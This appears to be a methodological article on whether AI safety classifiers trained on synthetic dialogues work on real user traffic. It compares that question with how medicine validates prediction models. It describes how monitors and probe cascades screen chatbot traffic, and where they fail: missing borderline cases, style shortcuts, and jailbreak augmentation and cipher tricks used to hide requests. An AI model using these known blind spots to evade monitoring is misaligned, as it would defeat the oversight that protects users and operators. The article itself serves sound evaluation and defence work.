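# When safety classifiers trained on synthetic dialogues transfer to real user traffic

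## What it means for a safety classifier to transfer

A safety classifier, also called a monitor or guard model, is a model that scores a message or conversation for a defined harm, such as instructions for making a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Companies that run chatbots rely on these classifiers because they have far more traffic than staff can read. Many classifiers are trained on synthetic dialogues, which are conversations, or just the user's side of them, written by a language model. They are then used on real traffic, the conversations that users actually have with the product. Transfer means that what a classifier learned from synthetic dialogues carries over to real traffic. This can refer to several different claims, and a classifier can satisfy one but fail another.

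### From a conversation to a flag

A safety classifier often checks more than the user's latest message. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block.

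A safety classifier outputs a score, usually a number between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and flags every conversation that scores above it. The score may come from a separate language model that reads the text, or from an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. Probes are cheap to run, so companies use them for the first round of screening. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that summarises current screening practice, describes a cascade in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 8% of it to a stronger model, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using the stronger model alone.

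The consequences of a false alarm can range from a weaker answer to a police referral. On Fable 5, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety*. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, quoted OpenAI as saying that reviewers can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police.

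*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) lists two alternatives to training on synthetic conversations: collecting and labelling examples by hand, and sampling real interactions. Both face the same obstacles. Harm is rare, so labelling random samples wastes nearly all of the labellers' time. Well under one in a thousand sampled prompts involved self-harm when Markov, Zhang and colleagues described OpenAI's moderation system in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023). Logs are also private, which is why Markov and colleagues could not release their production test data. Finally, old logs have no labels for a new policy. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in the summer of 2026, it developed new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

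Markov and colleagues used generated text to get started on categories that public datasets hardly covered. They said nobody knew whether such text could match the real-world distribution.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a classifier runs on 10,000 conversations, and careful reviewers then read them all and decide which were harmful. The numbers here are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
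|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 80 of 278, or about 29%. The flag rate is the share of all conversations that the classifier flags, correctly or not, 278 of 10,000, or about 2.8%.

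Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated from one column of the table, the first from harmful conversations and the second from harmless ones, so neither depends on how common harmful conversations are. Positive predictive value is calculated from a row that includes both kinds, so it falls when harmful conversations become rarer, even if the classifier still flags the same share of each kind.

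All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold, but discrimination, the degree to which harmful conversations score higher than harmless ones, does not. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the scores affects the AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91, but no patient would then reach the 10% risk at which surgeons often choose the more extensive operation.

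Such a division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated, about 30% of the conversations it scores at 0.3 are harmful. The crudest check compares the sum of the scores with the number of harmful conversations. If the scores of the 10,000 conversations add up to 500 and the reviewers find 100 harmful ones, the classifier overstates the risk fivefold on average.

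*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards), describes classifiers as "calibrated" to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of logged conversations between consenting users and ChatGPT. Calibration in this sense means setting a threshold, which doesn't show whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% probability.

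### How medicine tests a prediction model

Medicine has faced this kind of problem for decades. A clinical prediction model uses a patient's characteristics, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone, and note that clinicians routinely use very few published models.

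Clinical prediction models are developed and tested in recognised stages. In development, researchers choose the predictors and fit the model. Internal validation then checks it on the population that supplied the development data, by splitting the data or by resampling. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place, period or setting. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, say that the model must be tested exactly as its developers specified it, with no refitting, and that the new data must represent the people on whom doctors will use it. If the results show a need, researchers then update the model. The mildest form of updating is recalibration, which uses data from the new setting to correct the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks patients.

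Under this scheme, a developer who generates dialogues, trains on most of them and tests on a random remainder has done only internal validation. Collins and colleagues object even to calling the two halves of a random split "independent", since both come from one source. For example, *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a set of 53,333 dialogues that a language model produced from ten user personas and 200 scenario ideas. A random fifth of that set, held back for testing, would contain the same ten personas and nearly all the same scenarios, written by the same model. A high score on it would show that the classifier has learned what harm looks like in that model's dialogues.

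*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a random test split was badly misleading. A deep learning model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.78 on such a split. The figure fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched for age, sex and similar traits, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched on scanner model, order priority and other details of hospital process. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from the circumstances in which the hospital took the X-ray, and the random split could not reveal this because the training and test data shared those circumstances. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open safety classifier, warns of a similar problem in chat, where generated prompts tend to look too clean and a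 classifier can learn the artifacts of generation instead of the policy.

External validation does not permanently establish that a model transfers, either. Van Calster and colleagues call a single such study a snapshot of one place at one time, and conclude that nobody should describe a model as simply "validated". Patients and measurements change over time, and chatbot users presumably change faster.

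### What can differ between training data and traffic

Statisticians call any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use dataset shift. Write *x* for a conversation and *y* for its label, 1 if harmful and 0 if not. The joint distribution of the two splits in either of two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) describes what conversations look like, p(y) is the prevalence, p(y|x) is the probability that a given conversation is harmful, and p(x|y) describes what harmful and harmless conversations look like taken separately. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort the kinds of shift by which of these terms move:

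- Covariate shift changes the inputs, p(x), and leaves p(y|x) alone. Users paste in ten-page documents where the generated dialogues had three-line requests, but any given text would get the same label in both.
- Prior probability shift changes the prevalence, p(y), and leaves p(x|y) alone. Half of the training dialogues are harmful and very little of the traffic is, but the harmful conversations look the same in both.
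- Concept shift changes what counts as harmful, so that p(y|x) itself moves. A company rewrites its policy, and a health question that used to be off limits is now allowed.

The distinction matters because each kind of change damages different measures. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains why. Sensitivity, the false positive rate and the AUROC all depend on p(x|y), so a pure change in prevalence doesn't affect them. Calibration depends on p(y|x), which does change with prevalence, because a suspicious phrase is weaker evidence of harm when almost nobody means harm. Under a pure change in the inputs, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its discrimination may rise or fall with the case mix, which is the make-up of the population, including how hard its cases are.

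Van Amsterdam links this to cause and effect. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so populations tend to differ in p(y). In prognosis, present characteristics cause the later outcome, so populations tend to differ in p(x). The theory therefore predicts that AUROC will be more stable for diagnostic models. A review of cardiovascular models found thin support for this: the change in AUROC from original study to later validation varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models.

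In content moderation, it is not obvious whether the label causes the text or the text determines the label. If harm means the user's intention, the intention produces the text, as a disease produces symptoms. If harm means that the text breaks a written rule, the label follows from the text. Synthetic pipelines typically start from the label. The one behind the 53,333 dialogues fixes the category, block or allow, and then has a model write a conversation to fit. Reviewers of real traffic start from the text and decide on the label. So p(x|y) in the training data depends on what the generator writes for harmful and harmless users, and there is little reason to expect that real traffic will differ only in prevalence, the condition under which ranking performance carries over. The guarantee for calibration is also doubtful, because van Amsterdam's proof requires that every kind of input in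 the new setting could already have occurred in the old one, and users type things that no generator produced.

### Four claims under one word

A developer who reports that a classifier "transfers" to real traffic may be claiming any of four things. They follow the lines along which Van Calster and colleagues divide performance measures in their 2024 overview: discrimination, calibration, classification at a threshold, and usefulness for decisions. (They have a fifth group, which blends discrimination and calibration into one number.)

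One claim is that the ranking holds, meaning that harmful conversations in real traffic outscore harmless ones about as reliably as they did in testing. Some decline in ranking may come from the data rather than the classifier. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite a validation of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients resembled one another more and were therefore harder to tell apart. Synthetic dialogues can lead to a similar drop. The model that generated the 53,333 dialogues was told to avoid grey areas when it invented scenarios, but real conversations can fall in those areas.

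In medicine, a model's probabilities fail to transfer more often than its ranking does. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC, which measures only ranking, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, but its probabilities became much less accurate. At the start it predicted an average mortality of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when 2.8% died.

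A developer may instead mean that the threshold holds, so that the cut-off chosen in testing gives the expected sensitivity and false positive rate in use. The threshold can fail even when the classifier ranks conversations perfectly, if all scores are lower on real conversations than on generated ones. It can also hold when the predicted probabilities are wrong, since a change in prevalence alone affects neither rate. The two rates need separate evidence, and published results often take them from different sources. For Anthropic's original classifiers, *Exstill* reports that the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. These results measure the increase in refusals for real users, but not the share of real attacks caught. Setting a threshold on WildChat has the same gap, because it fixes how many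 conversations are flagged but not how many harmful ones are missed.

The last claim is that acting on the flags does more good than harm. Van Calster and colleagues stress that good discrimination and calibration cannot establish this, because neither measures how much harm mistakes do. In their ovarian tumour example, choosing extensive surgery at a 10% risk of malignancy means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated, so one correct decision counts as much as nine false alarms. With that weight, the 198 false alarms in the table above cancel 22 of the 80 catches, and the classifier is clearly better than none. If a false alarm is as bad as a catch is good, the 198 false alarms outweigh all 80 catches, and the product would be better off without the classifier.

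This weighing can justify using a classifier that looks poor by the other measures. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that a wrongly blocked user would still get an answer from a weaker model. Riley and colleagues also accept that a miscalibrated clinical model may be useful. But the benefit depends on what happens after a flag. If a company started sending flagged users to human investigators instead of to a weaker model, it would have to repeat the weighing, even if the classifier and the traffic stayed the same.

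## How synthetic training dialogues are made and what they leave out

OpenAI ran into the shortage of harmful examples when it built a moderation system for its language models. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, a labeller would have to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 that involve self-harm, and nearly 600,000 to find 100 hateful threats.

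OpenAI's main remedy was active learning, in which an early version of the classifier helps choose which production texts people label. The early version scores a large random sample. Labellers then receive a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. In one experiment, 1.85% of the texts chosen this way involved self-harm, compared with 0.09% of texts chosen at random. But active learning can't start without a classifier, which engineers call the cold-start problem. For categories such as self-harm and graphic violence, OpenAI worked around this with text generated by its language model GPT-3.

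The researchers wrote prompt templates and filled the slots at random. They used one template to request texts about self-harm. It specified the narrator, the narrator's age and sex, when the act took place, the type of text, the writing level and a word that had to appear, such as "camera". The text could not contain the phrase "self-harm". For categories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning, the researchers put existing harmful examples into the prompt and asked for more.

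In both cases OpenAI labelled the texts after the model had written them. Markov and colleagues also tried giving each generated example the label that its prompt had asked for. They generated twice as many of these examples as their labelled training set contained, and adding them made the classifier worse. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but those studies started with only a handful of labelled examples. Markov and colleagues suspect that once good labels are plentiful, the noise in generated data outweighs the benefit of having more examples.

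They also trained classifiers on three datasets and tested them on production traffic. The smallest dataset held about 90,000 public texts, the next added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the largest added a further 60,000 labelled production texts. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly) over the possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of test texts that should be flagged.

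| Category | Public texts | With synthetic examples | With production texts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Graphic violence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The comparison is a little unfair to synthetic data, because the researchers wrote these examples to fix particular weaknesses, chiefly in detecting hate, so small gains on self-harm are unsurprising. Still, Markov and colleagues had good reason to call it critical to collect training samples from production traffic. They warned of a large distribution shift between that traffic and public data. Production texts were usually much longer and contained worked examples for the model to imitate, which posts from Twitter or Wikipedia lack.

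### Three later procedures

Since then, developers have come to rely on generated dialogues for most of the training set.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's original classifiers, which start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring and producing certain regulated chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry, household cleaning products and everyday requests such as making a sandwich. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

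A "helpful-only" model, one without the training that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests, writes queries across all these categories and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then augments the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions or wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. These changes should preserve the meaning, so each new version keeps its original label. Finally, Anthropic adds harmless queries and answers that it collected from outside contractors without using production data. The developers use conversations with real users only after training, to set thresholds and measure refusals.

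McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, aimed more broadly to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice, whether or not anyone means harm. When they simply asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular words, so they split the task into steps.

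GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given subject, type of user and kind of consequence. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is discharging untreated waste into the sea, and another teacher's class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to keep the two as similar as possible. Language, length, tone and format varied from pair to pair but were the same within a pair, so both teachers plead for help with equal anxiety.

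In the last step, GPT-4o scored the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and its own confidence on the same scale. The researchers dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs in a text, and removed messages that contained the most predictive words. About 8,000 messages remained.

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger asked a model to write 15 dialogues, each with one request and one reply, for every combination of user persona, scenario and category. Each of the ten personas was a single sentence, plausible for both a harmful and a harmless request. The 200 scenario ideas were split evenly between requests to block and requests to allow. This would have made 10 × 200 × 2 × 15 = 60,000 dialogues, but the model produced 53,333.

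The model that wrote the dialogues was told to include the typos and muddled wording of real users, and to answer harmful requests in full, so that a classifier could learn from both sides of the exchange. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each dialogue on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user had a legitimate purpose. Filtering on those grades left 46,623 dialogues. They are based on far fewer scenario ideas, with about 267 dialogues per idea before filtering.

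### Labels that come before the text

The last two procedures are both designed to produce about as many harmful (or high-stakes) examples as harmless ones. This is sensible because a classifier needs plenty of both. But the training data then contain no information about how common harm is in real traffic, where the harmful share may be nearer to OpenAI's 0.04%.

The label in a generated set is usually chosen before the text is written, so it is wrong whenever the generator doesn't follow its instructions. How much this matters depends on how the dialogues are then checked. In Sharma and colleagues' procedure, the category in the constitution determines the label, and the filter screens for refusals and off-topic answers. Martin and Roger's grading step does check the labels, and filtering removed about one dialogue in eight. Some of those may have been removed for other reasons, but the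 figure suggests that labels based on the instructions alone would have been wrong for a noticeable share.

A model's check is less independent than a person's, particularly if the same model wrote the text. GPT-4o wrote and graded McKenzie and colleagues' training messages, then labelled the texts used to test their classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned only what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. To compare those labels with human judgment, they labelled 20 texts from each of six test sets themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the labels and with one another on only 78%, so GPT-4o is a reasonable stand-in for a human reader. But people disagreed this often even though GPT-4o had already removed the texts it rated as ambiguous.

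An instruction can also define harm more broadly than most readers would. Anthropic instructs its chemical-weapons classifier to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, because attackers use codes to hide their requests. The same rule covers a teenager who invents a secret alphabet with a chatbot. Flagging that conversation is a mistake if the developer wants to detect dangerous chemistry, but not if the goal is to detect possible evasion, and the label alone does not distinguish the two.

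### The missing borderline cases

All three procedures avoid cases near the boundary between harmful and harmless. Martin and Roger told the model to avoid grey areas in both the scenarios and the dialogues, even though the rules they gave it cover such cases. For example, the rules block a request for hacking tools but allow a question about which tools security professionals use.

McKenzie and colleagues reached a similar result by discarding examples rated in the middle of their scale. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to ensure that harmless queries "do not approach the classification boundary". For their chemical-weapons classifiers, they excluded one source of training data, attacks written by a model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks, because the supposedly harmless examples from that source were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the data noisier.

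Developers leave difficult cases out of synthetic training dialogues to keep the labels accurate. When a label comes from the instruction used to generate a dialogue, it is least reliable near the boundary between safe and unsafe content. A model asked to write an innocent question about toxic chemicals, for example, may well write one that a reviewer would flag. Wrong labels near that boundary would teach the classifier the wrong rule.

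The data give a classifier little information about where the boundary between harmful and harmless requests lies. If every harmful example is blatant and every harmless one is plainly innocent, many different boundaries separate the two groups equally well, and training settles on one of them for reasons that may have nothing to do with the policy. Toxicology students and crime novelists write requests that fall between the two groups, and so do people with bad intentions who phrase their questions carefully.

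Anthropic's permitted list narrows the gap somewhat, since it includes dozens of ordinary chemistry topics. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained without the harmless examples generated from that list were much less robust. In preliminary experiments, they also reduced false alarms by adding harmless topics that an earlier version had blocked too often to the list and retraining. This adds some information about where the line between harmless and harmful requests should be, but the new examples are still synthetic.

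McKenzie and colleagues' test could not have shown how much leaving borderline cases out of the training data hurt performance, because the test left them out too. The researchers took texts from outside sources, including medical records and social media posts, then removed those that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous and balanced the two classes.

### Style as a shortcut

A classifier can learn a generator's stylistic habits instead of the policy only if those habits correlate with the label. If one model writes both the harmful and the harmless dialogues, and writes all of them too neatly, the classifier can't use neatness to tell them apart.

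The choice of words in synthetic dialogues often gives away the label. McKenzie and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and the meaning of the message as a whole, correctly classified 88.9% of their training data. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" pointed to low stakes, even though the procedure that produced the data was designed to prevent such cues. The finished activation probe was also affected. It rated a message as high-stakes when the writer had only gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, and as low-stakes once the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

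The risk is greater when the harmful and harmless examples come from different kinds of author. If a model writes all the harmful examples and people write all the harmless ones, every difference between machine and human prose predicts the label. A classifier that relied on those differences would miss harmful requests typed by people. Anthropic's contractor pools increase this risk because they contain only harmless text, while the generated harmless examples reduce it. The net effect would depend on the proportions.

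Data written by people have the same problem. Before releasing one model, OpenAI's testers noticed that it gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets. Generated text can help correct such errors. An earlier OpenAI classifier had labelled the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful, so the researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Filling the slot with a demographic group made a hateful example, and filling it with an object such as a black blanket made a harmless one, so neither the insult nor the word "black" was enough to predict the label. These templates were among the synthetic examples that raised the score for hateful content from 0.42 to 0.55.

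In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could tell from a classifier's behaviour alone that it had been trained on synthetic data. They trained hundreds of small classifiers to judge film reviews, sort news stories by topic or detect spam, some only on real texts and others on texts written by one of four language models. They then gave each classifier 200 generated texts and recorded the average probability it assigned to the correct answer.

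Classifiers trained on generated text were more confident about generated text, and this difference was enough to identify them with 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 87% when the synthetic share of the training data ranged from 10% to 100%. The classifiers could also be identified by how evenly they spread their probability over the possible answers when given real texts. This worked 93% of the time for classifiers trained entirely on generated text, but only 68% of the time for those trained on a mix of real and generated text.

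Accuracy on generated texts was less informative, since both kinds of classifier tended to label them correctly. Wu and colleagues suspect that a text written to fit a label is easier to classify because the model fills it with typical features of its class. If so, a safety classifier's confidence on synthetic dialogues will be higher than is warranted on real ones. Basing generated dialogues on real conversations may not remove the problem, since the language models had paraphrased real texts to produce the news stories and the spam. The study did not include any harm classifiers. Its classifiers were fine-tuned versions of BERT and DistilBERT, which are far smaller and older than the models behind current safety classifiers, so the size of the effect could be quite different for current ones.

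### Obvious patients and healthy controls

Missing borderline cases are also a known problem in medical research. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that a diagnostic test can look excellent in early studies but perform worse in the clinic because the studies included the wrong range, or spectrum, of patients. This error is now called spectrum bias.

Spectrum bias typically arises in a case-control study, where researchers recruit people known to have a disease and, separately, people known not to have it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". Advanced disease is easier to detect, which inflates sensitivity. Healthy volunteers rarely have other conditions that resemble the disease, which lowers the false positive rate. In a clinic, doctors also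 see early disease and people whose symptoms have some other cause. A set of dialogues containing only blatant requests for weapons and obviously innocent requests has the same defect, because it leaves out subtle harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful.

In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured how study design biased estimates of test performance across 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Case-control studies overestimated this ratio about threefold compared with studies that recruited patients before anyone knew who was ill.

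For example, a classifier that flags 80% of harmful conversations and 2% of harmless ones has a diagnostic odds ratio of (80/20) ÷ (2/98) = 196. If that is three times too high, the true ratio is about 65, and the classifier catches 57% of harmful conversations at the same false positive rate.

The size of the bias varies considerably. A later analysis of 487 studies estimated a 4.9-fold overestimate in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But only five studies had that design, and the 95% confidence interval, from 0.6 to 37, is compatible with no overestimate. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), the reviewers removed four studies with separate control groups and found that overall accuracy hardly changed. The five remaining studies had a pooled sensitivity of 80%, but the confidence interval was so wide, from 59% to 92%,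 that a considerable bias could have gone undetected.

*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes another drawback of recruiting cases and controls separately. When researchers choose the number of cases and controls, they cannot calculate the positive predictive value because they do not know how many people each group represents. They cannot calculate it from a balanced set of dialogues either, for the same reason.

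For these reasons, methodologists recommend the design only for the first evaluation of a test. Researchers may have to use it anyway when the condition they are testing for is rare. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in a conference abstract published in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, explain that they used it to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school because so few children have the condition. Developers of safety classifiers can give much the same reason, since harmful conversations are rare in real traffic.

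The comparison with medicine understates the problem in one respect. An unrepresentative sample of patients distorts the estimate of a blood test's accuracy but doesn't change how the test works, so a better study can correct the error. Synthetic dialogues are used to train the classifier as well as to evaluate it. A study on real traffic would give a reliable estimate of its accuracy, but the classifier would keep the decision boundary it learned from clear-cut examples until someone retrained it on harder ones.

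## How real users' conversations differ from generated ones

A model that writes synthetic dialogues has to invent a user. People who evaluate chatbots often do the same. Instead of recruiting participants, they use a user simulator, a language model instructed to play the user. Several groups have recently compared these simulators with people. None of them was studying safety classifiers, but they prompt their simulators in much the same way as developers prompt the models that write training dialogues, so the same patterns probably appear in both.

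### Longer, tidier and more forthcoming

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, a similar collection. In each one, the user spent at least four turns on a single task, such as planning a trip or asking about a health problem. A model summarised the task in a short phrase, and a simulator then attempted the same task with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. Because the tasks match, differences between the real and simulated conversations mostly reflect how users behave rather than what they want.

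Six of the seven simulators came from three ordinary chat models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3. Each model played "a human user" in one run and, in a second, a persona written for the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. The seventh simulator, UserLM, is a small model that its developers trained on WildChat to write users' messages.

| User | Words per conversation | Lexical diversity | Error rate | Feedback gap | Self-disclosure gap |
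|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 59.0 | 9.17 | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 21.4 | 10.77 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 112.4 | 2.06 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, task persona | 524 | 117.4 | 2.95 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 153.4 | 9.91 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, task persona | 2,102 | 129.5 | 6.52 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 112.6 | 2.00 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
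| Gemma 3, task persona | 412 | 119.5 | 1.98 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The word counts cover only the user's side. Higher lexical diversity means a more varied vocabulary, and the error rate comes from an automatic grammar checker. The last two columns show how much each simulator's mix of feedback and mix of personal information differed from real users', from 0 (the same mix) to 100 (no overlap).

The chat models wrote between 2 and 14 times as much as real users. They praised the chatbot far more often and volunteered more about their relationships, past activities and plans. The models had been told in their instructions that people make typos, find typing an effort and reveal information bit by bit, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 still made less than a third as many errors as real users. GPT-5.2 with the generic persona roughly matched the real error rate but used more than four times as many words.

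UserLM departs from this pattern. It wrote less than real users, with a much narrower vocabulary and slightly more errors, and it came closest to them on feedback and self-disclosure. The test's design explains part of this. Some of the real conversations came from WildChat, which UserLM was trained on. Liu and colleagues also followed advice from UserLM's developers to reject any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which partly explains why it wrote less.

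Personas made self-disclosure less realistic. In all three chat models, a persona written for the task widened the gap with real users by at least 28 points, perhaps because a model given a biography tends to recite it. This matters for synthetic training data because developers often use personas to add variety.

Real users were sometimes more specific than generated ones, however. In one conversation, a user who wanted a diagnosis supplied a patient's blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and examination findings. UserLM, like any generator that works from a one-line scenario, had no case notes to paste in. Given only the task of analysing a patient's case, it described a 13-year-old boy with a panic attack and included little clinical detail.

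### Easier customers

Simulated users show the same friendliness when they have a complaint. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, normally played by a language model. The researchers paid 451 people to play the customers instead, on 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators facing the same agent.

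When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of human turns. It hedged in 14.6% of turns, compared with 7.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators also tended to give a name, email address and order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. The percentages are approximate because they come from word lists and pattern matching, but the differences are large.

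The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It succeeded less often with UserLM and three other specialised simulators, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' failure to follow instructions rather than to realism. UserLM sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It used the language of certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people. Training on real conversations had made UserLM resemble WildChat users in some respects, but the resemblance did not carry over to customer service.

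Zhou and colleagues also tried telling a simulator, GPT-5-mini, how people had behaved. Its similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks. Different groups of people score 92.7 for similarity to one another on the same scale. Some of the simulator's habits moved closer to human ones, while others moved further away.

The human side of this comparison is also imperfect, because the participants were paid to act out someone else's problem. A customer who has actually lost money may be less patient and less clear.

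### Less variety

A simulator could match the average user and still miss most of the ways users differ. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 24 simulators and 10,000 WildChat conversations, half about coding and half about writing. A language model described the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation, including how the user made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers converted these descriptions to vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters. They compared how real and simulated conversations were distributed across the clusters using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

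Real users with similar goals had a divergence from one another of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence from real users of 0.246. The closest on writing was UserLM, at 0.411, again with the advantage of having been trained on WildChat. So even the best simulators were about 9 times as far from real users as real users were from one another on coding, and about 20 times as far on writing.

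In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike or commanding users. It produced too many friendly, grateful users who began with a greeting and ended with a farewell.

Many simulators resembled one another more than any of them resembled people. The divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons between two simulators. Training a safety classifier on one model's dialogues and testing it on another's is therefore a weaker test, because both models may well differ from real users in the same ways. Mixing dialogues from different models helps only a little. A mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the best coding score from 0.246 to 0.226.

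The size of the gap depends on what is compared. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, all the simulators looked close to real users. They regard this as an artifact of shared words and subject matter. That is fair for a study of behaviour, but a safety classifier takes the raw conversation as input, so some of the behavioural differences may have little effect on its scores.

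### Training a classifier to spot the difference

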